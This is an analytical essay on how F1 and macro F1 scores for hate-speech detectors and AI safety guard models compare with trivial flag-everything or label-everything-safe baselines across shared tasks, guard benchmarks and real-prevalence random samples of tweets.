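One likely reason is the definition of the harmful class. OffensEval counted any profanity as offensive, so a swear word was nearly enough to decide the label. The HatEval organisers searched for words such as "bitch" and "refugee", then asked which of the resulting tweets were hateful, so the same words appeared in both hateful and non-hateful tweets. The three best English systems all wrongly flagged a tweet in which the writer affectionately repeats her mother's joke about being a "bitch". This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the organisers also searched for slurs in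 Spanish, where systems did much better.

In OffensEval's second task, systems had to decide whether each of 240 offensive tweets had a target, such as a person or a group, and 213 did. Labeling every tweet "targeted" gave a macro F1 of 0.470, and 14 of the 76 ranked teams scored below 0.5. The F1 for the untargeted class, which had only 27 tweets, counted for half of the macro F1. The winner, with 0.755, was a hand-written keyword filter from a team that had come 76th in the main task. It beat every neural network, although a keyword filter is about as simple as a classifier can be while still using the text.

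### GermEval 2025

The GermEval 2025 contest on German extremist tweets had three tasks: detecting calls to action, statements that support violence, and attacks on Germany's democratic order. The third task had four labels, from "nothing" to "subversive". *Overview of the GermEval 2025 Shared Task on Harmful Content Detection* (Felser, Spranger and Siegel, 2025) gives the class counts of the test sets but no trivial baseline. The trivial scores in the table are calculated from those counts.

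| Task | Most common label | Always that label | Best chance score | Lowest run | Median run | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to action | 90.3% | 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.539 | 0.788 | 0.870 |
| Violence | 92.8% | 0.481 | 0.500 | 0.671 | 0.791 | 0.868 |
| Democratic order (four labels) | 84.2% | 0.229 | 0.250 | 0.299 | 0.646 | 0.712 |

Every run beat the trivial classifiers, though the lowest runs in the first and third tasks did so by only 0.04 to 0.05. Bullard (2025), in *abullardUR@GermEval Shared Task 2025*, notes that offensive or toxic items made up 32% to 35% of the data in the GermEval contests of 2018, 2019 and 2021. When 34% of items are harmful, the always-safe classifier scores a macro F1 of 0.398. Part of any rise in macro F1 between those contests and the 2025 one could therefore come from harmful posts being rarer rather than from better systems.

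The organisers published macro-averaged precision and recall for each run. In the two-class tasks, these figures and the class sizes are enough to calculate how many tweets a run flagged and how many of those flags were correct. The test set had 289 calls to action, and the counts for that class are as follows.

| Program | Calls found | False alarms | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best run | 223 | 71 | 0.870 |
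| Organisers' baseline | 223 | 745 | 0.591 |
| Lowest run | 139 | 683 | 0.539 |
| Always-safe | 0 | 0 | 0.475 |

The baseline, a standard classifier trained on equal numbers of tweets from each class, found exactly as many calls to action as the winning run. It scored 0.28 below the winner only because it raised more false alarms, and its score was closer to the always-safe classifier's than to the winner's.

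In the violence task, the ranking of the systems depends on the cost ratio λ. The winner found 171 of the 241 violent tweets with 42 false alarms. The organisers' baseline, the general-purpose language model Qwen2.5 with a written prompt, found 223 with 489 false alarms and scored only 0.690. It missed 18 violent tweets and the winner missed 70, so the baseline has the lower total cost when a miss counts for more than about 8.6 false alarms. Law-enforcement agencies, which Felser and colleagues name among the intended users, might well set λ higher.

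### Gaming chat in 2026

In a contest at the 2026 EEUCA workshop, 35 teams competed to sort chat messages from the online game World of Tanks into six classes: non-toxic, insults, other offensive content, hate or harassment, threats, and extremism. The dataset had about 53,000 messages, according to *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026* (2026), a paper by one of the teams. The organisers ranked teams by macro F1.

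Trivial classifiers score very low on macro F1 here. Non-toxic messages make up 81% of the training data and 4,351 of the 5,375 test messages. Labelling every message non-toxic gives an F1 of 0.895 on that class and 0 on the other five, for a macro F1 of 0.149. Random guessing can score at most one sixth, or 0.167. The third-placed system, described in *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (Guragain, Estecha Garitagoitia and colleagues, 2026), scored 0.644, more than four times the score from labelling everything non-toxic. It also had the highest accuracy of any team, 0.906, but labelling every message non-toxic would have reached 0.809.

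Macro F1 makes a constant classifier much easier to spot with six classes than with two. But it does this by giving the rarest classes a large share of the score, and some of them have very few examples. *PSK@EEUCA 2026* (Pulipaka, 2026) reports the full test results of the fourth-placed system, a fine-tuned version of the eight-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1.

| Class | Test messages | F1 |
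|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | 4,351 | 0.943 |
| Insults | 742 | 0.744 |
| Other offensive | 235 | 0.437 |
| Hate or harassment | 36 | 0.427 |
| Threats | 8 | 0.333 |
| Extremism | 3 | 0.857 |

The system found all three extremism messages and wrongly labelled one other message as extremism. Labelling that message correctly would have raised its macro F1 from 0.623 to at least 0.647, above the third-placed system's 0.644. Missing one of the three would have lowered its score by about 0.03. A program that recognised only the three extremism messages and called everything else non-toxic would score 0.316, twice the score for calling every message non-toxic, though only three labels would differ.

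This also casts doubt on some of Pulipaka's conclusions from the test scores. Pulipaka trained seven models, adding from none to 15% synthetic data, and their test scores ranged from 0.465 to 0.623 without a steady trend. Pulipaka concludes that 5% is the best amount and that the test messages follow a different labelling pattern from the validation messages. Both may be true, but with three extremism messages and eight threats, chance could move the scores by several points.

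### A keyword list and a majority-class predictor

Some classifiers that use the text are crude enough to be nearly trivial. In *HierSentNet*, Alve, Naznin and colleagues (2024) compared 24 versions of two simple learning methods, logistic regression and a support vector machine, on the 24,783 tweets on which Zhang and Luo's network got an F1 of 0.30 for hateful tweets. As a check, they added a program that flags any tweet containing at least one of 178 words and phrases from a hate lexicon.

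The keyword program had an F1 of 0.452 on hateful tweets. Only one of the 24 trained versions did better, with 0.454, and the others ranged from 0.339 to 0.449. The differences among the best of them are smaller than the variation between test splits. Flagging every tweet would give an F1 of 0.109, so the keyword list does help identify hateful tweets.

Alve and colleagues point out that 52.9% of the tweets the list flagged were not hateful, and take this as confirmation that keyword lists confuse hate with profanity. But in their own table, the 12 model versions trained to give extra weight to rare classes, which had the highest F1 scores on hateful tweets, were wrong even more often, in 53.6% to 62.6% of their flags. Most of the other 12 made fewer wrong flags, but all 12 found less than a third of the hateful tweets, while the list found 43.5%.

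The trained models may do no better than the lexicon because they too rely mostly on words. Alve and colleagues tried one of them on HateCheck, a collection of short test sentences, and it recognised only 31% of the hateful ones. It did best on sentences with slurs (49%) and worst on those that express hate by negating a positive statement (21%). The lexicon came with the data set, so it may fit these tweets unusually well. Alve and colleagues also did not test pretrained language models, which most contest teams now use.

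In the other case, the classifier's developers noticed the problem themselves. For *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier, Celadon, to filter toxic passages out of old books and newspapers used to train language models. Celadon rates each passage from 0 to 3 on five kinds of harm. On discrimination by disability, its precision, recall, F1 and accuracy were all 0.985. Arnett and colleagues call these figures misleading because Celadon achieves them by mostly predicting 0, the rating of 97.9% of the training passages. Its "weighted accuracy", which is meant to allow for the uneven classes, was 0.697.

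Celadon's reported F1 is almost certainly weighted F1, because its recall equals its accuracy in every category. If the test passages have the same mix of ratings as the training passages, always answering 0 would earn a weighted F1 of 0.969 on disability, only 0.016 below Celadon. Celadon's lowest F1 is 0.806, on violence, but that is also the category where it is furthest ahead of always answering 0, which would score 0.497. Always answering 0 on disability would get a macro F1 of only about 0.25 over the four ratings, which would have made its weakness clear.

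### The reasons organisers give

The organisers of these contests justified macro F1 in a sentence or less. HatEval's organisers chose it because it is independent of class size, and OffensEval's chose it because of the "strong imbalance" between the classes. Felser and colleagues call macro F1 "an obvious choice" because it treats all classes equally. These reasons don't cover how high a classifier can score without reading the text, though HatEval and OffensEval did publish trivial baselines.

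Such short justifications are typical of the SemEval contests in Opitz's survey. Opitz rates the justification in 14% of the overview papers as weak, and lists OffensEval's sentence about imbalance among the typical examples. Class imbalance alone is not a reason to choose macro F1, because several other measures also give rare classes more weight, and they can rank systems differently.

Opitz examines a 2017 SemEval contest on whether tweets were positive, negative or neutral. The organisers ranked 37 systems by average recall over the three classes and named two joint winners, one of which had recalls of 88%, 51% and 65%. The fifth-place system had recalls of 70%, 64% and 67%, and the highest accuracy of the top eight. Opitz argues that it might be the better choice for someone who doesn't know which mixture of tweets to expect. When Opitz counted citations, the first-listed winner had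 555 and the other 271, while none of the next six systems had more than 30. A ranking may therefore influence which methods other researchers notice.

Opitz advises printing the measure's formula, justifying the measure by the mix of classes expected in use, reporting more than one score, and naming several winners when there is no strong case for any single measure. Opitz does not recommend one measure for all contests.

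## How much of a guard model's average F1 could be had by flagging everything?

Flagging everything would achieve two thirds of the best guard's average F1, or a little more, on the test suites that guard developers now use. On the six response sets in *HaloGuard 2.0*, flagging every response would give an average harmful-class F1 of about 56 out of 100, compared with 83.6 for the best guard. On the seven prompt sets in *HaloGuard 1.0*, flagging every prompt would give an average between 62 and 70, compared with 92.1 for the best guard.

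Developers rank guard models by benchmark-averaged F1, the mean of harmful-class F1 over several test sets, usually with separate averages for prompts and responses. Astroware's two reports use seven prompt sets and six response sets, and Zaratiana and colleagues use five and four. Every set has the same weight, so 400 responses from HarmBench count as much as 5,978 from SafeRLHF. The average leaves out safe-class F1, so macro F1's ceiling of 0.5 for trivial classifiers does not apply.

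Zaratiana and colleagues call their scores macro-averaged F1, but the numbers fit only harmful-class F1. One of their test sets, SimpleSafetyTests, contains only harmful prompts. A guard that misses any of them has no true negatives and at least one false negative, so its safe-class F1 is 0 and its two-class macro F1 is below 50 out of 100. GLiGuard scored 97.7 on this set, so that score can't be two-class macro F1.

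### Six sets of responses

Astroware lists the harmful share, π, of each response set. Flagging everything in a set gives an F1 of 2π / (1 + π). The last two columns of the table cover the 17 guards from other developers.

| Test set | Responses | Harmful | Always-harmful F1 | F1 of the 17 guards | Guards below always-harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 | 50.0% | 66.7 | 60.4 to 88.2 | 2 |
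| SafeRLHF | 5,978 | 55.2% | 71.1 | 42.5 to 70.5 | 17 |
| BeaverTails | 3,021 | 57.4% | 72.9 | 62.4 to 86.6 | 4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 813 | 48.5% | 65.3 | 63.7 to 87.6 | 1 |
| XSTest | 446 | 17.5% | 29.8 | 63.4 to 94.7 | 0 |
| WildGuardTest | 1,689 | 16.7% | 28.6 | 49.9 to 80.7 | 0 |
| Average | | | 55.7 | 62.3 to 83.6 | 0 |

Every guard has a higher average F1 than a classifier that flags everything, although Google's ShieldGemma-9B leads by less than seven points. On individual datasets, the flag-everything classifier beats the guards in 24 of 102 comparisons, 17 of them on SafeRLHF. Astroware copied the 17 guards' scores from two other reports, so the comparison is fair only if those reports used the same mixture of SafeRLHF responses.

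A guard can score below always-harmful and still be good at telling harmful responses from safe ones. If it never raises a false alarm, its precision is 1 and its F1 is 2R / (1 + R), where R is its recall. Always-harmful has an F1 of 2π / (1 + π), so the guard scores higher only if it catches more than a share π of the harmful items, which is 55% on SafeRLHF. A cautious guard with a narrow policy can easily fall short of that, and ShieldGemma's policy, according to Hu, covers only four types of harm.

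Astroware's own guard also ranks first only because of SafeRLHF. It averages 83.63, just ahead of two versions of Qwen3Guard at 83.57. On SafeRLHF it scores 81.7, while the best rival scores 70.5. Over the other five sets it averages 84.0, against 86.3 for the four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard.

### A guard that judged the question instead of the answer

Astroware found that an early version of its response guard made little use of the responses. In the training data, 97.8% of the harmful responses were harmful from the first word, so the guard could learn to classify responses from the user's question alone.

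To test for this, Astroware generated 332 questions with two answers each, one safe throughout and one that turns harmful partway. A guard that bases its decision on the answers should flag only the harmful one. The early version did so for 13.9% of the questions. It flagged both answers for 45.8%, neither for 40.4%, and never only the safe one. When it flagged a harmful answer, it typically did so 40 tokens (word fragments) before the harm began.

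This guard averaged 72.8 on the six response sets, more than Llama Guard 3 (70.5), Llama Guard 4 (68.9) or either size of ShieldGemma. It is not strictly trivial, because it reads the question, which is often a good clue to whether the answer is harmful. But a guard can evidently score 72.8 while making little use of the answer it is supposed to judge.

Astroware then trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 further responses, built around matched pairs of this kind, and released a model that averages the weights of the original and the copy. In an earlier round of that work, the copy alone caught more harm in the middle of a response than the averaged model did (72.6% recall against 47.6%), but its benchmark average was lower (76.3 against 81.0). Astroware advises developers who care most about catching harm early to lean towards the copy.

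### Seven sets of prompts

Always-harmful, which flags everything, scores higher on the prompt sets because some of them contain no safe prompts. It makes no mistakes on those sets, so its F1 there is 100.

| Prompt set | Harmful share | Always-harmful F1 | F1 of the guards in *HaloGuard 1.0* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 100 | 84.4 to 100 |
| HarmBench | 100% | 100 | 57.3 to 100 |
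| Aegis 2.0 | 53.9% | 70 | 70.6 to 89.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | about 30% | 46 | 66.5 to 87.4 |
| ToxicChat | about 8% | 15 | 51.3 to 84.5 |
| Aegis | a third to two thirds (assumed) | 50 to 80 | 67.8 to 91.4 |
| WildGuardTest | a third to two thirds (assumed) | 50 to 80 | 54.3 to 96.2 |
| Average | | 62 to 70 | 70.0 to 92.1 |

HarmBench's share of harmful prompts follows from its being a list of harmful behaviours. The shares for OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat are worked out from one guard's published scores. On ToxicChat, for example, that guard missed 58% of the harmful prompts, wrongly flagged about 2% of the safe ones and had an F1 of 50.6, which is only possible if roughly 6% to 10% of the prompts are harmful.

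ShieldGemma-27B, the largest guard in the comparison, has the lowest average F1, 70.0, which is at the top of the range for the always-harmful classifier. Zaratiana and colleagues use five prompt sets that leave out ToxicChat and Aegis. Flagging everything scores lower on those two than on the sets with no safe prompts. On the five sets, the always-harmful classifier would average 73 to 79, compared with 69.6 for ShieldGemma-27B.

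The sets without safe prompts can also influence how developers design a guard. Zaratiana and colleagues tried a rule that overrides a "safe" verdict whenever another part of their model names a type of harm, so it can only add flags. The rule raised F1 by 4.3 points on SimpleSafetyTests and 3.2 on HarmBench, where extra flags cannot be wrong, but lowered it by 4.0 on OpenAI Moderation. The average over all five sets rose from 87.0 to 87.7, and they made the rule the default. Over the three sets that contain safe prompts, the average fell from 82.0 to 80.6.

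Labelling errors may also raise the F1 score from flagging everything. Astroware re-examined 1,420 of its prompt guard's apparent errors and judged that 77% of the misses were harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful, such as a request for a joke about men, but that only 3% of the false alarms were mislabelled. Flagging a harmless prompt that is labelled harmful counts as correct. However, Astroware judged the labels by its own written policy, so some of these labelling errors may be disagreements about what counts as harm.

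### Recall alone, and three kinds of F1

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) compared their small guard for Russian and English with 34 others on 19 groups of tests. Seven of the groups contain only attacks. For those, they report recall and warn that it doesn't measure how often a guard blocks harmless requests.

They also distinguish three scores that other papers might all call F1. "Macro-F1" is the mean of the F1 scores for the two classes, and "harm-F1" is the F1 score for the harmful class alone. "Combined-F1" uses the same formula as harm-F1 but comes from a second evaluation program, which sometimes scores different rows. On Russian requests disguised by tricks such as swapped keyboard layouts, their guard has a macro-F1 of 0.866 and a harm-F1 of 0.852.

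A harmful-class score can mislead even when safe items are present, as it does on one of Oblakov and colleagues' test sets. They held back its 156 Russian dialogues until the guard was final. Every request is an attack, so a guard that catches 91% of them has a harm-F1 of 0.953, and they point out that an always-unsafe classifier would score perfectly. Of the replies, 85 are harmful and 71 are safe. The guard caught 66 of the harmful replies but also flagged 40 of the safe ones, for a harm-F1 of 0.691. Flagging all 156 replies would have scored 0.705. The guard's two-class macro F1 is clearly higher, at 0.602 against 0.353 for flagging everything.

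Some of the other guards did flag almost everything. On the English part of XSafety, a set of mostly harmful prompts, four guards flagged at least 95% of the safe items. Three of these had F1 scores of 96.0, 73.0 and 71.7, and the best of the remaining 31 guards had 67.5. The guard with 96.0 flagged every safe item, which implies that at least 92% of the items are harmful. The guard with 71.7 also flagged every safe item. If all the guards faced the same items, it caught only about 60% of the harmful ones, so it outscored 31 guards despite being more likely to flag a safe prompt than a harmful one.

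Oblakov and colleagues do not use F1 for their overall ranking. For each set with both classes, they take the harmonic mean of recall and the share of safe items let through. They then combine the 19 group scores with a geometric mean, so a 0 on any group makes the overall score 0. A program that flags everything scores 0 on every group that contains safe items, and therefore 0 overall.

### Safety-Flag: seven balanced sets

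Hu balanced harmful and harmless items in Safety-Flag, the benchmark whose error rates the section on costs used, because a benchmark with only harmful items rewards a model that flags everything and hides its false alarms. Safety-Flag has about 1,400 items, about 200 from each of seven existing benchmarks, and roughly half are harmful. The sources cover harmful answers, adversarial prompts, harmless prompts that sound dangerous, offensive dialogue, veiled insults to groups, and everyday moral judgments.

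Hu ranks five general-purpose language models by two-class macro F1, computed for each source and then averaged over the seven sources. The models get the same instruction for every item and choose between (A), flag, and (B), do not flag. The last column of the table is calculated from the models' overall error rates, and the two constant classifiers are added for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy | Two-class macro F1 | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Harmful-class F1 |
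|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.827 | 0.824 | 0.272 | 0.075 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.795 | 0.793 | 0.151 | 0.261 | 0.78 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.745 | 0.733 | 0.403 | 0.102 | 0.78 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.678 | 0.639 | 0.098 | 0.541 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 0.443 | 0.848 | 0.077 | 0.67 |
| Always-harmful | 0.500 | 0.333 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Always-safe | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Llama-3.1-8B flags 85% of the safe items and has the same harmful-class F1 as a program that flags everything. On the moral-judgment items, it flagged every one. OLMo-2-7B misses more than half of the harmful items but separates the classes much better. Its recall exceeds its false-alarm rate by 36 percentage points, compared with 7.5 points for Llama. OLMo scores higher on two-class macro F1, 0.639 to 0.443, but Llama scores higher on harmful-class F1, 0.67 to 0.59. Averaging harmful-class F1 over the seven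 sources widens Llama's lead, lowering OLMo's score to 0.54.

Balancing the classes therefore isn't enough by itself. It is the two-class average that pulls always-harmful down to 0.333.

Hu also compared four dedicated guards on six of the sources, excluding the moral judgments, which those guards aren't meant to detect. ShieldGemma-9B flagged only 4% of the safe items but missed half of the harmful ones, which works out to a harmful-class F1 of 0.65, slightly below that of the always-harmful classifier. WildGuard flagged 13% of the safe items and missed 11% of the harmful ones, for an F1 of 0.88.

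The order of the answer options can change how much a model flags. When Hu swapped the letters so that (B) meant "flag", Llama's false-alarm rate on the harmless-but-alarming prompts fell from 97% to 33%, with almost no new misses. On the moral judgments, OLMo instead flagged more after the swap. Its miss rate on immoral actions fell from 80% to 2%, while its false-alarm rate on the other actions rose from 3% to 73%. Its accuracy barely moved, from about 0.59 to 0.63, but its harmful-class F1 rose from about 0.33 to 0.72, mostly because it flagged more.

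Hu uses the risk formula from the section on costs to map which model has the lowest risk, depending on how common harmful content is and how heavily a miss counts. A larger Qwen model, which Hu leaves out of the ranking for technical reasons, has the lowest risk over most of the map. OLMo has the lowest risk when harmful content makes up 5% or less of the total, but only if misses don't count too heavily. The larger Qwen does better again once a miss counts for more than about 3.7 false alarms at 5% prevalence, or about 19 at 1%. Gemma has the lowest risk only where harmful content is common and misses count heavily.

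### Sixteen changed verdicts

On a set with few harmful items, flagging everything gets a very low harmful-class F1, but changing a few verdicts can shift a real guard's score a lot. Oblakov and colleagues ran their guard on the same 945 Russian responses, of which only 61 are harmful, using their two evaluation programs that load and run the model differently.

| | First program | Second program |
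|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses caught | 51 | 50 |
| False alarms | 23 | 38 |
| Precision | 0.689 | 0.568 |
| Harmful-class F1 | 0.756 | 0.671 |
| Two-class macro F1 | 0.868 | 0.821 |

The second program produced fifteen more false alarms and one more miss. This net increase of 16 errors is less than 2% of the 945 verdicts, yet harmful-class F1 fell by 8.5 points. Two-class macro F1 fell by about half as much because safe-class F1 barely changed. Many guards near the top of the published rankings are separated by a point or less, so the order of two such guards could easily depend on the software used to run them.

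### A separate threshold for every benchmark

Most guards score each item and flag those above a threshold. A developer can raise the benchmark average by choosing a different threshold for each test set, and Astroware measured a gain of about three points from doing this with its response guard. Astroware instead uses one rule for all six sets, because in real use there is no way to tell which test set a request resembles.

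When a guard model's threshold is tuned on the test data, the model can never score below always-harmful on that data, because one of the available thresholds flags everything. If ShieldGemma-9B flagged everything on the three response sets where it scores below always-harmful, its average F1 would rise from 62.3 to 69.6 without any improvement in its ability to recognise harm.

Astroware's single rule partly shares the problem, because Astroware chose its two cut-offs by trying many values on the six benchmarks themselves. When it chose them using half of the items in each benchmark and tested them on the other half, the average fell only slightly, from 83.6 to 83.3, but this put it below the 83.57 of the two Qwen3Guard models. This check does not cover the training data. Astroware built the 106,043 corrective responses partly from the guard's errors on the same six benchmarks. It removed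 copies and near-copies of the test items, but the responses still target the kinds of mistake the guard made on them.

Economists call the general problem the winner's curse. The highest bid in an auction often comes from whoever overestimated the value the most, and the threshold with the best score on a sample is often one that scored well there by chance. Lipton and colleagues argue that F1 is especially prone to this. With accuracy, every item helps to estimate how good each threshold is, so the chance of picking a bad one shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, and a wrongly chosen threshold tends to be close to the best one. With F1, the estimate for a high threshold depends on the few items above it, so a far worse threshold can get the best score by chance.

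For a classifier whose scores carry no information, this danger fades once a benchmark has more than the (1 − π) / π² items given earlier, and the guard benchmarks have far more. That number is 2 at a prevalence of 50%, about 30 at WildGuardTest's 16.7%, and about 144 at ToxicChat's 8%. An uninformative guard with a threshold tuned for each benchmark would therefore flag nearly everything, and its average F1 on the six response sets would be close to 55.7.

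Tuning the threshold does not always help a real guard much. Oblakov and colleagues found that the ideal threshold for each of their three development sets improved two-class macro F1 by at most 0.003, but a better threshold added 0.061 on the 945 responses alone.

### Why developers keep using harmful-class F1

The main defence of average F1 is that it should be read alongside other metrics. *HaloGuard 1.0* argues that a guard which blocks too many harmless prompts is impractical and one which misses harm isn't a safety layer, so it reports precision, recall and both error rates along with F1 instead of relying on accuracy. A classifier that flags everything would be exposed by its false-alarm rate of 100%. Astroware's smaller prompt guard has a false-alarm rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5%, so its average F1 of 90.9 doesn't come from flagging everything. The defence is weaker for the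 larger guard because the report gives two different pairs of error rates, 4.7% and 7.7%, and 3.5% and 9.6%.

Oblakov and colleagues give a good example of why the error rates are needed. On Russian replies about cybercrime, half of them harmful, their guard caught every harmful reply but also flagged 37% of the safe ones, and its harm-F1 was still 0.843.

Convention matters too. Zaratiana and colleagues say they follow the protocol of WildGuard, an earlier guard. If everyone reports the same measure, developers can copy rivals' scores instead of running every model again, as Astroware did for its 17 response guards. Two-class macro F1 would also be a poor replacement on the sets without safe items, because one missed harmful item halves the score.

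The choice of measure matters for only some comparisons. In the Safety-Flag table, Gemma ranks first on both measures, ahead of Qwen and Mistral, and the rankings differ only for the two models with strongly one-sided errors.

Lipton and colleagues consider precision and recall more informative when reported separately, but they accept that people sometimes need a single number, for instance to choose a winner among competing systems. They add that a high F1 from flagging everything need not be a problem on a single test, because if flagging everything earns 0.9, readers can adjust their idea of a good score. That adjustment is harder with an average, because the score from flagging everything differs from set to set. On the response benchmarks it ranges from 28.6 to 72.9, so an F1 of 70 is strong on WildGuardTest but worse than flagging everything on BeaverTails, and it counts the same in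 the average either way.

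## What happens to the score when harmful content is as rare as it is in real use?

A detector's macro F1 drops towards that of a classifier that labels every post safe, even if the detector's error rates stay the same. A detector that catches 90% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones has a two-class macro F1 of 0.925 when half of the posts are harmful. Its score is 0.514 when 0.16% are harmful, the share of hateful tweets that researchers found in a random sample from Nigeria. The classifier that labels every post safe scores 0.333 when half of the posts are harmful and 0.4996 when 0.16% are.

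### One detector on four mixtures

In the precision formula from earlier, πR / (πR + (1 − π)f), the first term of the denominator is the share of all posts that the detector flags correctly, and the second is the share that it flags wrongly. Dividing the first by the second separates the detector from the posts it faces:

correct flags per false alarm = [π / (1 − π)] × [R / f].

The first factor depends only on how common harmful posts are, and the second only on the detector. Here R/f is 0.9/0.05 = 18, so on a balanced set the detector correctly flags 18 posts for every false alarm. If 10% of posts are harmful, there are nine safe posts for each harmful one, and the ratio of correct flags to false alarms falls to 2. At 1% it is 0.18, and at 0.16% it is 0.03. The counts in the table are for 10,000 posts.

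| Harmful share | Harmful posts caught | False alarms | Precision | Harmful-class F1 | Two-class macro F1 | Always-safe macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 94.7% | 0.923 | 0.925 | 0.333 |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 66.7% | 0.766 | 0.867 | 0.474 |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15.4% | 0.263 | 0.618 | 0.497 |
| 0.16% | 14 | 499 | 2.8% | 0.054 | 0.514 | 0.500 |

The detector's lead over always-safe shrinks from 0.59 to 0.39, 0.12 and finally 0.015. Between the second row and the last, the false alarms hardly change, but the harmful posts almost disappear, leaving few correct detections to offset the false alarms. By the break-even formula derived earlier, always-safe scores higher than this detector once fewer than about 0.07% of posts (one in 1,400) are harmful.

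The detector's ability to tell harmful posts from safe ones is the same in every row, so a reader who took 0.867 and 0.514 for the scores of a good system and a useless one would be wrong. The burden on whoever handles the flags does change, though. The detector raises one false alarm for every two harmful posts it catches at 10%, and 35 for every single one at 0.16%. On the cost rule from earlier, a platform at 0.16% is better off with always-safe unless it counts a miss as worse than 35 false alarms. (Some measures stay constant as prevalence changes, and the next section compares them.)

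A higher threshold would help. To make as many correct flags as false ones, a detector needs a ratio of recall to false positive rate (R/f) equal to the number of safe posts per harmful one, which is 624 when 0.16% of posts are harmful. At 90% recall, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 0.14% of safe posts, about one thirty-fifth of its present rate.

### Enriched test sets and random samples

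In *Automatic Detection of Online Jihadist Hate Speech*, De Smedt, De Pauw and Van Ostaeyen (2018) trained a support vector machine on 45,000 tweets from supporters of jihadist groups and 45,000 other tweets, and reported an F1 of 82%. They cautioned that they had tested the classifier under "lab conditions", with equal numbers of both kinds, and that in real life there would probably be thousands of safe tweets for every hateful one.

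They did not calculate the effect, but it can be estimated from their error counts. Over the three rounds of cross-validation, the system caught 84% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 19% of the safe ones. With 1,000 safe tweets per hateful one, it would raise about 230 false alarms for each hateful tweet it caught. Its macro F1 would be 0.45, below the 0.50 from labelling every tweet safe. This estimate may be too harsh, because about 70% of the safe tweets they collected came from 66 accounts, such as those of reporters and imams, that write about Islam, Iraq or Syria. The system might raise fewer false alarms on tweets about cooking or sport.

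One of their further tests shows the same problem with accuracy. On a mix of 50 jihadist manifestos and 450 Wikipedia articles, the system labelled 86% of the documents correctly, but labelling every document safe would have been 90% accurate. Macro F1 correctly ranks the system higher, at about 0.73 compared with 0.47 for labelling everything safe.

Projections like these assume that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same outside the test set. Checking this requires labelling a random sample of real posts, which is expensive because almost all of them are harmless. *NAIJAHATE* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) drew 30,000 tweets at random from 2.2 billion by users in Nigeria, and three Nigerian annotators labelled each one as hateful, offensive or neutral. Only 49 were hateful, or 0.16%. About ten times as many were offensive, meaning that they insulted someone but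 not for belonging to a group.

They also built test sets in the usual way, by seeking out hateful content, much as HatEval's organisers did when they over-represented hateful tweets. One set came from searches for hate-related keywords and from tweets that a model had flagged as likely to be hateful, and between a quarter and a third of it was hateful. Another contained the tweets that ten different models scored highest, and half of those were hateful.

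They scored models by average precision, which ranks the tweets from most to least suspicious and averages precision over all levels of recall, so it needs no threshold.

| Model | Held-out part of the enriched set | Top-scored tweets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all models | 73.8% | 81.9% | 20.9% |
| NaijaXLM-T, adapted to Nigerian Twitter | 83.4% | 89.3% | 33.7% |
| GPT-3.5, with a written instruction | not tested | 60.3% | 3.1% |
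| Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector | not tested | 60.2% | 4.3% |

Rarity explains a large part of the drop. A random ordering has an average precision about equal to the share of hateful tweets, which is 50% in the top-scored set and 0.16% in the random one, so the 33.7% on the random set is still about two hundred times better than chance. But the hateful tweets also differ between the enriched and random data. In the keyword-based part of the enriched data, 7.5% of the hateful tweets contained none of the search words, compared with 94% in the random sample. A detector that has learned the search words will therefore look better on the keyword-based data, whatever the share of hateful tweets.

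Training on posts from a different country lowered the score much further. A model trained on HateXplain, a collection of labelled US posts, scored 84.2% on its own held-out data and 0.6% on the random Nigerian tweets. It gave very high hate scores to a Hausa phrase for "how are you" because one of the words is spelled like an American antisemitic slur.

For NaijaXLM-T, the best F1 on hateful tweets at any threshold was 0.395, and no threshold gave both precision and recall above 0.5. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the model makes too many errors to be used for removing tweets automatically. Its two-class macro F1 at the best threshold would still be about 0.70, because nearly all safe tweets are easy to classify and the F1 on that class is close to 1. A reader used to contest tables would consider 0.70 a decent result.

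### Offensive posts that are not hateful

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *HATEDAY*. They started with all 375 million tweets from 21 September 2022 and took 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and four mainly English-speaking countries, 240,000 in all. Three people again labelled each tweet. The hateful share averaged 0.7%, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

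Averaged over models, languages and countries, average precision on the random tweets was 9.4%. The same models got 40% on existing academic data sets and 87.2% on HateCheck, the collection of short test sentences. The table gives the best result on these tweets for each language and country.

| Tweets | Average precision of the best model |
|---|---|
| French | 37.7% |
| Spanish | 34.1% |
| German | 19.3% |
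| Portuguese | 14.5% |
| Indonesian | 11.1% |
| Arabic | 10.2% |
| English | 10.1% |
| Turkish | 6.5% |
| India | 42.9% |
| Nigeria | 30.9% |
| United States | 12.3% |
| Kenya | 9.1% |

The figure for India is high partly because hate is more common there, which by itself raises average precision. Tonneau and colleagues also found that models did better where the groups covered by academic data sets matched the groups that hateful tweets actually attacked (a correlation of 0.76 over the twelve samples). The mismatch was often in political hate, which academic data sets mostly neglect and which made up as much as 66% of the hate in German.

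Enriched data can also rank models in the wrong order. In one example from HateDay, the best open-source model scored 90.2% on academic Indonesian data and Perspective scored 65.5%, but on random Indonesian tweets they scored 3.5% and 11.1%. The ranking of models was fairly stable across test sets in the Nigerian study, so an enriched set would have been good enough there for choosing the best model.

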